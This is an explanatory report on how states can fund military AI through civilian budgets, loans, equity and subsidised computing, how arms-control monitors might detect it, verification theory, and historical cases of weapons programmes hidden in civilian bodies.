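# Detecting military AI programmes funded through civilian budgets and subsidies

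## How civilian money reaches military AI, and what a monitor must establish

A military AI programme is an organised effort to develop or adapt artificial intelligence for armed forces, whoever pays for it. The work ranges from software that sorts satellite pictures to weapons that pick their own targets. Defence ministries pay for much of it, and that spending appears in defence budgets, at least within a total. But states can also pay through science ministries, companies they own, state banks and publicly funded computing centres, and anyone who reads only the defence budget will miss that money. This matters for arms control because a government that had promised to limit some kind of military AI could break the promise using these other sources while its defence accounts showed no sign of it.

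Off-budget military spending means resources that serve the armed forces but that the official defence budget leaves out. It can be public, as when a science ministry announces a research grant on its website and the work also benefits the army. Secret spending can also be on-budget, as with a classified line in a defence budget. AI suits off-budget funding because it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The method that teaches a program to find cracks in a bridge from drone footage will also teach it to find tanks.

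Verification is how parties to an agreement judge whether the others comply. It can rest on declarations, inspections and satellite images, or on examining financial accounts. The monitor may be a treaty organisation, an intelligence service or a research institute. Besides money, a monitor can try to track compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Compute is usually measured by the number of specialised chips and the number of arithmetic operations they perform, abbreviated FLOP.

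### Six channels

The simplest channel is a grant from a civilian ministry, such as science or industry. The ministry records the grant as expenditure and the recipient, a company or a university, records it as income, but neither has to disclose much about its purpose. A budget may give one figure for a whole research programme, such as "advanced sensing", and a monitor can identify the individual projects only if the ministry publishes its list of awards.

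A state-owned enterprise, a company that the state owns or controls, can instead pay for research out of its own sales, without any ministry spending anything. The company records the cost under research and development, mixed with the cost of its civilian products. This affects the state's accounts only indirectly, through a smaller dividend or, if the company runs short of money, new capital from the state. Companies listed on a stock exchange have to publish accounts, but an unlisted parent or subsidiary may publish none.

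With state equity, a public fund buys shares in a firm. Governments commonly record this as an exchange of cash for another asset, so it need not count as expenditure even though the firm can spend the money. The purchase appears on the fund's balance sheet, in the firm's share capital and in the register of shareholders. China's state-backed guidance funds buy stakes in firms in favoured industries this way.

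A preferential loan is a loan on better terms than the market would give, because the state orders, guarantees or subsidises it. The bank records the loan as an asset and the borrower records it as a debt. The subsidy is only the interest the borrower avoids, which in a year is *L* × (*m* − *p*), where *L* is the amount outstanding, *m* the market rate and *p* the rate the borrower pays. A government that compensates the bank will record a payment, and one that guarantees the loan may list the guarantee among its possible liabilities. A government that tells its own bank to lend cheaply may record nothing, and the cost then appears as lower profit at the bank.

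Tax relief involves no payment. Suppose that the tax on profits is 25 per cent and the law lets firms deduct their research spending twice. Each million dollars of research then saves a profitable firm an extra $250,000, which lowers the tax charge in its accounts. The government collects that much less revenue. Some finance ministries estimate the revenue lost through each scheme, but these totals do not identify the firms or projects that benefited.

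Free or subsidised computing time is the funding channel most specific to AI. The centre's operator, perhaps a city, a university or a telecoms company, pays for the chips, electricity and staff. The subsidy may not appear in the user's accounts, since no money changed hands. If a city issues vouchers instead, the subsidy becomes a cash payment and appears in the city's budget. Otherwise the best record is a non-financial one, the centre's own log of who used how many chips and for how long.

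A civilian grant can also free a firm's own resources for military work. A company that wins a grant for traffic cameras can move its own engineers from the cameras to a missile seeker. Its accounts will still accurately show that the grant paid for traffic cameras, so the grant's stated purpose may be a poor guide to what it made possible.

### Open policy and deliberate concealment

None of these channels is improper in itself, and governments often advertise them. Britain's National Security Strategic Investment Fund supports firms in dual-use AI and quantum technology. *Defense Dividends* (2026), Phenomenal World's critical study of private finance in the arms industry, puts the planned increase in the fund's money at £330 million between 2025 and 2029. The same study describes a €1 billion "fund of funds", set up with the European Investment Bank, to help defence start-ups grow. Private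 investors put in far more. Venture capital deals in defence technology rose from $27 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2025, and this money would not appear in state budgets even if they were published in full.

China's policy of joining its civilian and defence industries, research and procurement is called military-civil fusion. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Beijing has encouraged the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the state-owned defence conglomerates to work more closely with civilian organisations. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two of the PLA's AI contracts in CSET's data for 2023 and 2024, close to three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. It is less clear whether the policy produced this mix of suppliers. CSET does not claim that it did, and armies in countries without such a policy also buy from young technology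 firms.

Deliberate concealment is a narrower category, in which a government or firm misstates a purpose, hides a customer or routes a payment so that outsiders will not connect it with the armed forces. The accounts can look the same whether or not there is concealment. A science ministry that funds "object recognition in aerial images" may be sincerely interested in crop surveys, may know that the army will want the result and see no reason to mention it, or may have chosen the title to mislead. The use of a civilian channel therefore does not prove concealment. To show it, a monitor has to find a contradiction, such as a supposed crop-survey project whose training images are all of armoured vehicles.

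### The example programme

A hypothetical state-owned electronics firm sells cameras to ports and traffic authorities, and sights to the army. It sets out to train a model that recognises military vehicles in drone footage. The science ministry gives it a $20 million grant for "robust recognition of objects in aerial images". A state bank lends it $100 million for five years at 2 per cent, when a commercial bank would have charged 5. A city-subsidised computing centre lets it use 500 chips free for 40 days. The defence ministry pays nothing during the training, but may later buy the finished software as part of a new generation of drone sights.

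The firm has $120 million in cash, though it must repay most of that and may spend part of the loan on port cameras. If it repays the whole loan at the end, the subsidy in the loan is $100 million × (0.05 − 0.02), or $3 million a year and $15 million over the term. The computing time is 500 × 24 × 40 = 480,000 chip-hours, worth $1.2 million at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. State support therefore totals about $36 million ($20 million from the grant, $15 million from the loan and just over $1 million from the computing centre), none of which appears in the defence budget. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the training takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

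The computing time is the item most directly connected to the model, although it is the smallest in money. The loan, nominally the largest sum, provides the least evidence of what the firm is building.

### Four questions for a monitor

To get from figures like these to a finding that a state has broken an agreement, a monitor has to answer four questions in order:

1. Is there spending or computing that the declared activity does not explain?
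2. Is it for AI?
3. Is it military?
4. Does it break a rule?

Answering the first question requires a baseline for what a firm or computing centre of that kind can be expected to spend or consume. The second question arises because chips, engineers and electricity are also used for weather forecasting, film effects and ordinary software. The third question is about attribution, which means showing that a given sum, supplier or computation serves a military purpose. The fourth question is legal, and a monitor can have excellent evidence on the other three and still have no violation to report.

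Doubt accumulates because the probability of a breach is the product of the probabilities at each step, each assuming that the earlier answers were yes. A monitor who is 80 per cent confident at each of four steps ends with 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, which is a weak basis for accusing another government.

Starting from unexplained funding also has a weakness, because every sum in the example programme has an explanation. The ministry did make a research grant, the bank did lend to an industrial firm, and the computing centre exists to give local companies free computing time. A monitor who looks only for anomalies would answer "no" to the first question and stop. In such a case, it may be better to begin with the third question, starting from a firm that already sells to the army and tracing where its money came from.

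### What rules exist in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the fourth question has little to apply to, because no agreement specific to military AI has binding verification.

International humanitarian law, which among other things requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, applies to autonomous weapons. But states have not yet agreed on a protocol specifically for them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block a deal, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

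The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for government experts to develop an instrument within two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The conference did not produce one, even though 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly vote in October. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five states that voted against as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

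Even a binding version might not cover the example programme. The experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weaponry combined with other components so that the whole can pick out a target and attack it with no human operator stepping in. A recognition model alone is at most one of those components, and a finished system in which a soldier must approve each shot also falls outside the description. Under that draft, states were still to take its prohibitions into account in design and development, the stages that the grant, the loan and the free computing time support. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that the text the experts adopted in September 2026 drops the references to design and development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted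 on changes.

The December draft had no verification clause either. It called on each state to review the legality of its own weapons and to investigate incidents internally, and it encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

In September 2026 the United States and China made a separate agreement to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, at a summit that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes as lacking major breakthroughs. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written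 statement from the talks includes this commitment, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. As Bessent described it, the commitment does not limit what either side may build or how it pays for it.

Wider declarations exist, but they have less force. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine, and such resolutions do not bind states. In February 2026 a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, produced 20 principles. According to REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026),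 45 states have endorsed them, but not the United States or China. More than 60 had endorsed the previous summit's document, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. Signatories undertake to share information on how they oversee military AI, which would help a monitor a little, but only "where consistent with national security", as quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

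Guterres made a broader appeal on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports. The framework would include testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. This is still a call to begin discussions, and the summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, as Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* notes. Two days later a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft concerns non-military uses of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after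 divided vote* (2026). Diplomats thus discuss civilian and military AI separately, although a target-recognition model funded by a science ministry has a civilian budget and a military purpose.

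## Theory: why dual-use funding makes arms control hard to verify

Even a treaty that covered civilian and military AI together would need verification, and states have often preferred no treaty to the inspections it would require. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer an explanation that later work on AI agreements has taken up. They ask why the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output, when rivals could in principle reach the same outcome more cheaply by agreeing to limits. Fear of secret cheating, the usual answer, does not by itself explain why deals fail, because a state that wants others to believe it can let them in to look.

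### The trade-off between transparency and security

An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns the layout of the base, which would help in an attack on it. Coe and Vaynman include this risk in a model with two states, A and B. In each round, A either offers B a settlement of their dispute or takes a costly step, such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. B chooses whether to admit A's monitors, and then whether to invest in new arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. A detects it with probability *τ*, which is low when A has only its spies and satellites and higher when B admits monitors.

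B has no reason to cheat secretly on a deal if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating, where *G* is how much better off B would be if it acquired the new arms than if it were caught and punished. On the left, *S* is the value that the two states save by avoiding conflict, which is the most that A can offer as a reward for compliance. B loses this reward if the new arms appear or if A detects the attempt first. The factor *δ*, just below 1, discounts the future.

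Suppose, in invented units, that *S* is 15, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 0.2, and ignore discounting. Cheating then gains 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 9 for B and puts (0.2 + 0.8*τ*) × 15 at risk. The two are equal when *τ* is 0.5, so A needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting an attempt in each round. If A's satellites can achieve that alone, the states can make a deal without inspections, but otherwise B must allow inspections.

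But the access B grants also improves A's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of access, A would do better to exploit what it had learned than to keep its word, so B will not grant that much. A deal with inspections is possible only if the least access that reassures A is no greater than the most access that is safe for B. In the example, a deal is possible if the safe limit corresponds to a detection probability of 60 per cent, but not if it corresponds to 40 per cent, even though both states would gain from one. If access did not help A in a war, the model would always allow a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

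Coe and Vaynman test the model on three cases. In Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, the same security office concealed the country's weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not examine one activity without learning about the other. Iraq obstructed them even after it had suspended the programmes, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could watch under construction for years, but not aircraft, because nobody could verify where civilian industry ended and military industry began. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. American and Soviet negotiators worked around the problem in the 1980s, when they agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. They dropped the idea of inspections at any time and place,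 and the United States devised a sensor, for use at a missile factory, that would identify the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

These arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This is good evidence that the trade-off has arisen in some very expensive rivalries, but weaker evidence that it was usually the deciding obstacle.

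### Distinguishability and integration

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In 2023 Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe proposed two properties that affect it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates them with missiles and biology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and is hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets.

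Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether civilian and military development follow the same path, how armed forces deploy the technology, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian product to military use. Integration is how deeply the technology has spread through both the civilian economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely to have the same chance of catching a violation when distinguishability is low, and each inspection reveals more unrelated information when integration is high.

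Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies on both properties. Some changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

| Distinguishability | Integration | What they expected | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | 2, including long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Low | Low | Close inspections, at a tolerable risk | 6, including nuclear technology |
| High | High | Reliance on intelligence or restricted inspections | 16, including warships and aircraft |
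| Low | High | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements | 5, including cyber weapons and recent drones |

Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it through a programme partly hidden in civilian organisations. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and most states have accepted such inspections.

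The most informative cases are technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet space rockets and military missiles then used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow refused the inspections that Washington wanted at both. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this change to better satellites. The two explanations are compatible but have different implications for AI, because better sensors would help little if military and civilian programmes had no visible differences.

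Civilian and military spacecraft became harder to tell apart once spacecraft could dock with one another, because a vehicle built for repairs could also disable a rival's satellite. In the 1978 and 1979 talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, but had trouble devising a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

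Five cases are not many, and Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed the theory, also did the classifying. The 24 technologies do not include AI, though they expected it to fall in the dead zone. They suggested that states might do better to regulate how armies use such technologies than to limit who has them.

### How civilian funding alters the problem

The route the money takes can affect both properties, although neither theory deals with budgets and the source of funding is not a physical feature of a technology. When a defence ministry pays for a laboratory, the payment is a clue to the laboratory's purpose, and that clue disappears if a science ministry pays for the same work. In the example programme, the grant's title, the firm's engineers and the borrowed chips would look much the same if the aim were to find capsized boats.

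Civilian funding also means an inspection would expose more. To find out what the example firm's grant paid for, an inspector would have to see staff records, image collections and customer lists that its civilian and army businesses share. The firm would worry about revealing its trade secrets, and the army would worry about revealing details of its sights.

Dual-use funding also gives inspectors more places to look. Suppose that a science ministry supports 200 image-recognition projects and that one of them is a cover for military work. Inspectors who visit 20 projects a year at random have a 10 per cent chance of visiting the cover project that year. They would have to visit 100 a year for an even chance, and the state would risk disclosure at every one. Inspections of the bank and the computing centre would add to this total.

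The hardest difficulty arises when nobody has cheated. Years of civilian grants leave a country with engineers, chips and labelled aerial photographs, so it can arm much faster than a country that starts from nothing. Governments between the wars similarly worried that air forces could convert airliners into bombers. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this head start raises *λ*, the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before the other side can react. If *λ* in the earlier example rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the detection probability that A needs rises from 50 to about 69 per cent. That is above the 60 per cent that B can safely allow, so the deal fails although B has hidden nothing. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned all motorised vehicles, including civilian ones, so that any violation would stand out. The loss to the civilian economy might well have been too great,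 and a general limit on AI would meet the same objection.

Civilian funding may help a monitor in one way, because civilian premises can be easier to enter. Coe and Vaynman point to Iran's 2015 nuclear deal. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because access to the bases would have revealed targets. A university laboratory with a science grant may likewise be easier to open than a weapons laboratory. This advantage is lost if military work is done in the same building, as it is at the example firm.

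Scholars disagree about how far AI differs from these earlier technologies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that civilian and military AI are identical technologies in different settings, so restricting only the military kind is impossible. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about some agreements. They think states could learn to verify rules on computing in data centres with about five years of serious effort, though they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons. Part of their reasoning is that chips are physical and finite, so the more a state can account for, the fewer remain for secret work. This approach avoids having to sort all AI into civilian and military. However, it would not establish whether the example programme is military, because the computing centre could declare all 500 chips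 accurately and the purpose of the training would still be in doubt.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring tools can make arms control agreements more difficult. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a set amount of computation. To check compliance, each side would want to know how many chips the other had, how it connected them and how heavily it used them. With AI tools, analysts could combine these data with satellite images, hiring records and power consumption to work out how fast the other country could expand its computing in a crisis. They could also store the data and analyse them later with better tools.

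A government that fears espionage will release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which further increases the fear of espionage. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, but the agreement may not survive them.

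*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an earlier study of four technologies, rates small satellites as making agreements more likely, because a state can use them without asking permission and they create no new exposure. It rates AI analysis as making agreements less likely, largely because a government cannot easily show others what its secret algorithms extract from the data. Daley's loop therefore applies most strongly where monitoring needs the other side's cooperation. Only some financial evidence needs it. Anyone can read a published budget or a procurement notice, but a bank's ledger is available only if someone hands it over, and it lists far more than the payments in question. Governments may also publish less once they realise how much others can infer from public records.

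Daley's main remedy is "filterability". A monitoring system should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The missile-factory sensor of the 1980s worked in a similar way. For the example programme, an auditor trusted by both governments might read the whole loan account and report only whether the money had gone to suppliers of military equipment. Daley also wants experts from both sides to test possible ways to evade monitoring together, using agreed assumptions and independent replication, so that opponents cannot present every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless.

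He expects these measures to slow the loop rather than break it, and he describes filterability against a hostile state as conjecture. The argument for the loop is based on incentives, and nobody has measured the loop's strength. The argument also assumes that both governments want at least a limited agreement.

### How much verification is adequate?

The usual reply to such pessimism is that verification does not have to catch everything. Woolf (2011) writes in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that the United States has regarded a treaty as effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Secretary of State George Shultz defended the 1987 missile treaty on these grounds, telling the Senate that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" (quoted in Harack et al.). American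 officials knew that the Soviet Union would be able to hide some violations, but judged that these would not be militarily significant.

What matters enough is a political judgement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. According to Daley, neither figure came from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Governments can also raise verification as a pretext. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* cites the chief American negotiator in the missile talks around 1970, who recalled that President Nixon had told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. He wrote that Nixon must have known the Soviets would probably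 refuse.

By the American standard, a monitor might not need to find the example programme. One recognition model with about $36 million of state support would hardly change the balance between two large armies. Equipping thousands of drones with the model might change it, but that would involve orders, test flights and training for soldiers, all of which leave more traces than a research grant.

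The reply is weaker on timing. Warships took years to build, but the firm's training run takes 40 days, and its annual accounts may appear many months later. By then the army could have copied the software to every drone that can run it. Daley makes the general point that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model gives information but no warning. Financial records are therefore better at revealing a build-up over several years than at revealing a single training run.

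### How far weak signs go

Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that A may miss cheating but never mistakes innocent behaviour for it. They acknowledge that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. False alarms are a serious problem with civilian funding because innocent projects share many features with hidden military ones.

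Suppose, for illustration, that a science ministry funds 1,000 projects and 100 of them conceal a military programme. Before further checks, the probability that any one project does so is 10 per cent. Suppose also that state-owned electronics firms run 60 per cent of the hidden projects and 40 per cent of the innocent ones. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly state ownership favours a military explanation over an innocent one, is 60/40, or 1.5. State-owned firms then run 60 hidden projects and 360 innocent ones, so a project at such a firm has a 60/420, or about 14 per cent, probability of concealing a military programme. For a project elsewhere, the probability is 40/580, or about 7 per cent, which is still too high to rule out a military programme.

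A stronger sign helps more. Suppose that firms test their products at an army range in 50 per cent of the hidden projects and 10 per cent of the innocent ones, a ratio of 5. Suppose also that the two signs are independent within each group, so that the first makes the second neither more nor less common. Then 30 hidden and 36 innocent projects have both signs, and the probability that a project with both is hidden rises to 30/66, or about 45 per cent. An innocent explanation is still slightly more likely, even though both signs point towards a military programme. If only 1 per cent of all the projects were hidden, the same signs would raise the probability to just 7 per cent.

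Signs that come from the same dual-use firms are rarely independent. A state-owned electronics firm is likely to have a science grant, a cheap loan from a state bank and free computing time, because the institutions providing them all favour such firms. A monitor who gave each sign a ratio of 1.5 and multiplied them would get a probability of about 27 per cent. But if the three signs always occur together, this counts the firm's ownership three times. They apply to the same 60 hidden and 360 innocent projects as before, so the correct probability is still 14 per cent.

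Testing at the army range can mislead in the same way. If the army lets only state-owned firms use the range, every project tested there has the first sign, and 50 hidden and 90 innocent projects have both. The probability that a project with both signs is hidden is then about 36 per cent instead of 45. A useful second sign has to separate hidden projects from innocent ones among state-owned dual-use firms. A collection of training images with thousands of tanks and no boats might do this.

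## Historical cases: weapons programmes hidden in civilian bodies

Germany after 1919, the Soviet Union from 1974 and Iraq in the 1980s all broke treaties by developing banned weapons inside civilian organisations. Enough files and testimony have since emerged to compare what these governments were doing with the signs that outsiders had at the time.

### Germany: the Lohmann affair

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having submarines or military aircraft. In early 1923 Captain Walter Lohmann, who ran the German navy's transport division, took charge of its secret funds. He spent much of the money through companies that looked commercial, according to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, a history based largely on captured German records. Three German shipyards used his subsidies to run a submarine design bureau in the Netherlands, which kept in touch with naval headquarters through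 a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz. In 1926 he arranged for one of the bureau's designs to be built at Cadiz, in Spain. The same year he bought an aircraft company to test "commercial" planes that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers. Severa, a flying service he financed, trained about a dozen young naval officers a year.

The money totalled about $30 million. At least $25 million came from selling warships that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap, and another $2.5 million was the navy's share of a fund for resisting the French occupation of the Ruhr. Most of the money reached the projects through the Berliner Bankverein, a private bank in which Lohmann bought a controlling interest in March 1925, so a supplier's books would show a payment from a bank and not from the navy. Lohmann chose the one inspector who audited the funds, and the inspector had no authority to question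 what Lohmann spent them on.

In 1926 the government asked parliament for money to build a naval officers' school near Kiel, and a deputy worked out that the school already existed. The Social Democrats suspected secret funds and demanded closer control of military spending, but this did not uncover the scheme.

Lohmann was exposed through his support for Phoebus, Germany's third-largest film producer. As the secret funds ran down, he had tried to replenish them with business ventures, including selling bacon to the British and raising sunken ships by encasing them in ice. He also backed Phoebus, hoping it would make patriotic films and provide foreign offices where he could place agents. The company had a share capital of about $1 million, but between 1924 and 1927 Lohmann gave it more than $2.5 million, partly through loans that he guaranteed in the name of the state. He told his superiors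 about only one of five grants.

In 1927 Phoebus failed to hold its annual shareholders' meeting or publish a financial report. Kurd Wenkel, a financial writer at the newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt*, was following the company's decline and by mid-July suspected that it had official support. A former director who had resigned in disgust told him about the guaranteed loans. Wenkel checked the story independently and published it on 8 and 9 August.

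Financial evidence thus came first, but Wenkel wrongly concluded from it that the navy was subsidising films to strengthen the political right. He also disclosed Lohmann's connection with the Berliner Bankverein. According to the CIA study, pursuing that connection could have exposed most of the secret work. The government put pressure on the newspaper, and nobody pursued it. In parliament a Communist deputy, Ernst Schneller, correctly said that Lohmann was involved in building submarines in Spain. But he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping to prepare an attack on the Soviet Union, and the mainstream press ignored him.

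Foreign newspapers missed the treaty violation, and the American embassy showed little curiosity about Lohmann's motives in its reports. According to the CIA study, it is more likely that London and Paris chose to overlook the affair than that their intelligence services failed to understand it. The study was written without access to British or French diplomatic reports, so this remains a guess. If it is right, better financial evidence would have made little difference, because a violation has consequences only if another government wants to act on it.

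After the scandal, the German government also hid its spending better. A commission that included the finance minister and the head of the audit office now had to approve every secret project. The navy diverted money from items in its published budget into a secret "B" budget, run by an official who could not start projects himself. Spending on illegal work rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933 without another such scandal. Monitors looking for failing companies with mysterious backers, as in the Phoebus case, would not have detected this spending.

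Some information still came out in March 1929, when the magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article on secret military aviation. It reported that Severa had been transferred to the airline Lufthansa, supposedly for coastal flights, although Lufthansa already had a seaplane department. In 1931 Germany's supreme court sentenced the writer, Walter Kreiser, and the editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for revealing military secrets.

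### Germany: the Mefo bills

After Hitler took power in 1933, rearmament needed far more money than a naval captain could conceal. Hjalmar Schacht, president of the central bank, devised a way for the state to buy arms without recording the purchases in its budget. The nominal buyer was a shell company with a civilian-sounding name, the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Metallurgical Research Company), or Mefo. Krupp, Siemens and two other industrial firms put up its share capital of at most 1 million Reichsmarks. Mefo was formally private, but the defence ministry and the central bank each appointed one of its two directors.

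An arms manufacturer that delivered 1 million marks' worth of guns would write a bill for that sum, payable by Mefo in six months. It could sell the bill to any German bank at once for 980,000 marks, which was the full sum less six months' interest at 4 per cent a year. The bank could keep the bill as an investment or, in its last three months, sell it to the central bank. When a bill fell due, the parties could extend it, for up to five years in all. The army therefore had its guns and the manufacturer had its cash before the government had to enter any payment in its accounts.

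On paper, Mefo bills were ordinary trade credit to a metallurgical firm. German banks already knew the method, because the previous government had paid for public works with similar bills, the Öffa bills of 1932. Given this civilian precedent, the form of the bills alone could not reveal a military purpose. The total could have revealed it, but the government kept that secret. By 1938 there were about 12 billion marks of Mefo bills, some 12,000 times the company's share capital and more than any metallurgical research company could have owed on its own account.

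The bills concealed the cost of rearmament for longer than they concealed rearmament itself. Germany announced in March 1935 that it had an air force and would reintroduce conscription, so foreign governments no longer needed bank records to know that it was breaking the treaty. Allied prosecutors used captured documents to explain how the scheme worked at the Nuremberg trial after the war. The bills could therefore have served as a warning for little more than a year, and after that mainly as a measure of how fast Germany was arming.

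### The Soviet Union: Biopreparat

In the 1950s the Soviet Union started to hide reserve capacity for biological weapons inside civilian plants. In April 1974 it set up Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons, came into force in March 1975, with the Soviet government as one of its three depositaries (the governments that keep the official copies). Biopreparat grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 staff, with five major research institutes focused on military work, three pilot plants and five factories that could make either civilian products or weapons agents. It did produce medicines, so its cover was partly true.

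How the money reached the civilian organisation is the least known part of the case. According to people who worked in the system, the defence ministry commissioned the weapons research and state planners allotted the resources to the civilian organisation. Soviet factories did not publish accounts and traded at prices set by officials, so even a complete list of payments would have been hard to interpret. Western analysts could not agree on the size of the total Soviet defence budget.

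The one striking physical sign of the programme that outsiders had was an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979, which killed at least 68 people. The spores had escaped from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether this was plausible. An investigator who traced the outbreak to the laboratory at the time would have learned that the army was working with anthrax, but would not have found the much larger civilian network.

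A defector revealed the network, and no financial discovery is known to have played a part. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four of the sites, where their hosts denied any offensive work. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, confirmed Pasechnik's account after leaving for the United States in 1992. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

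### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from building nuclear weapons and required inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre of Iraq's civilian atomic energy commission near Baghdad, and checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared. In the 1980s, some staff at the centre worked on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The project later came under the ministry for industry and military industry and took the cover name Petrochemical Project 3. Its main enrichment method used very large electromagnets. American scientists had used this method in the 1940s, and most foreign experts thought it too inefficient for anyone to revive.

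The Iraqi state paid for the nuclear project and bought much of its equipment abroad through front companies and on credit. Here, too, investigators found part of the financing early. On 4 August 1989, a year before Iraq invaded Kuwait, American investigators raided the Atlanta branch of Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, an Italian state-owned bank, after two employees told them that the branch was keeping loans off its official books. The branch had lent Iraq more than $4 billion, partly under American government guarantees for food exports. Some of the money went to industrial and military purchases, and investigators traced links to a network buying machine tools for weapons factories. How much of the money served the nuclear project is disputed, and the discovery of the loans did not reveal the project's electromagnets.

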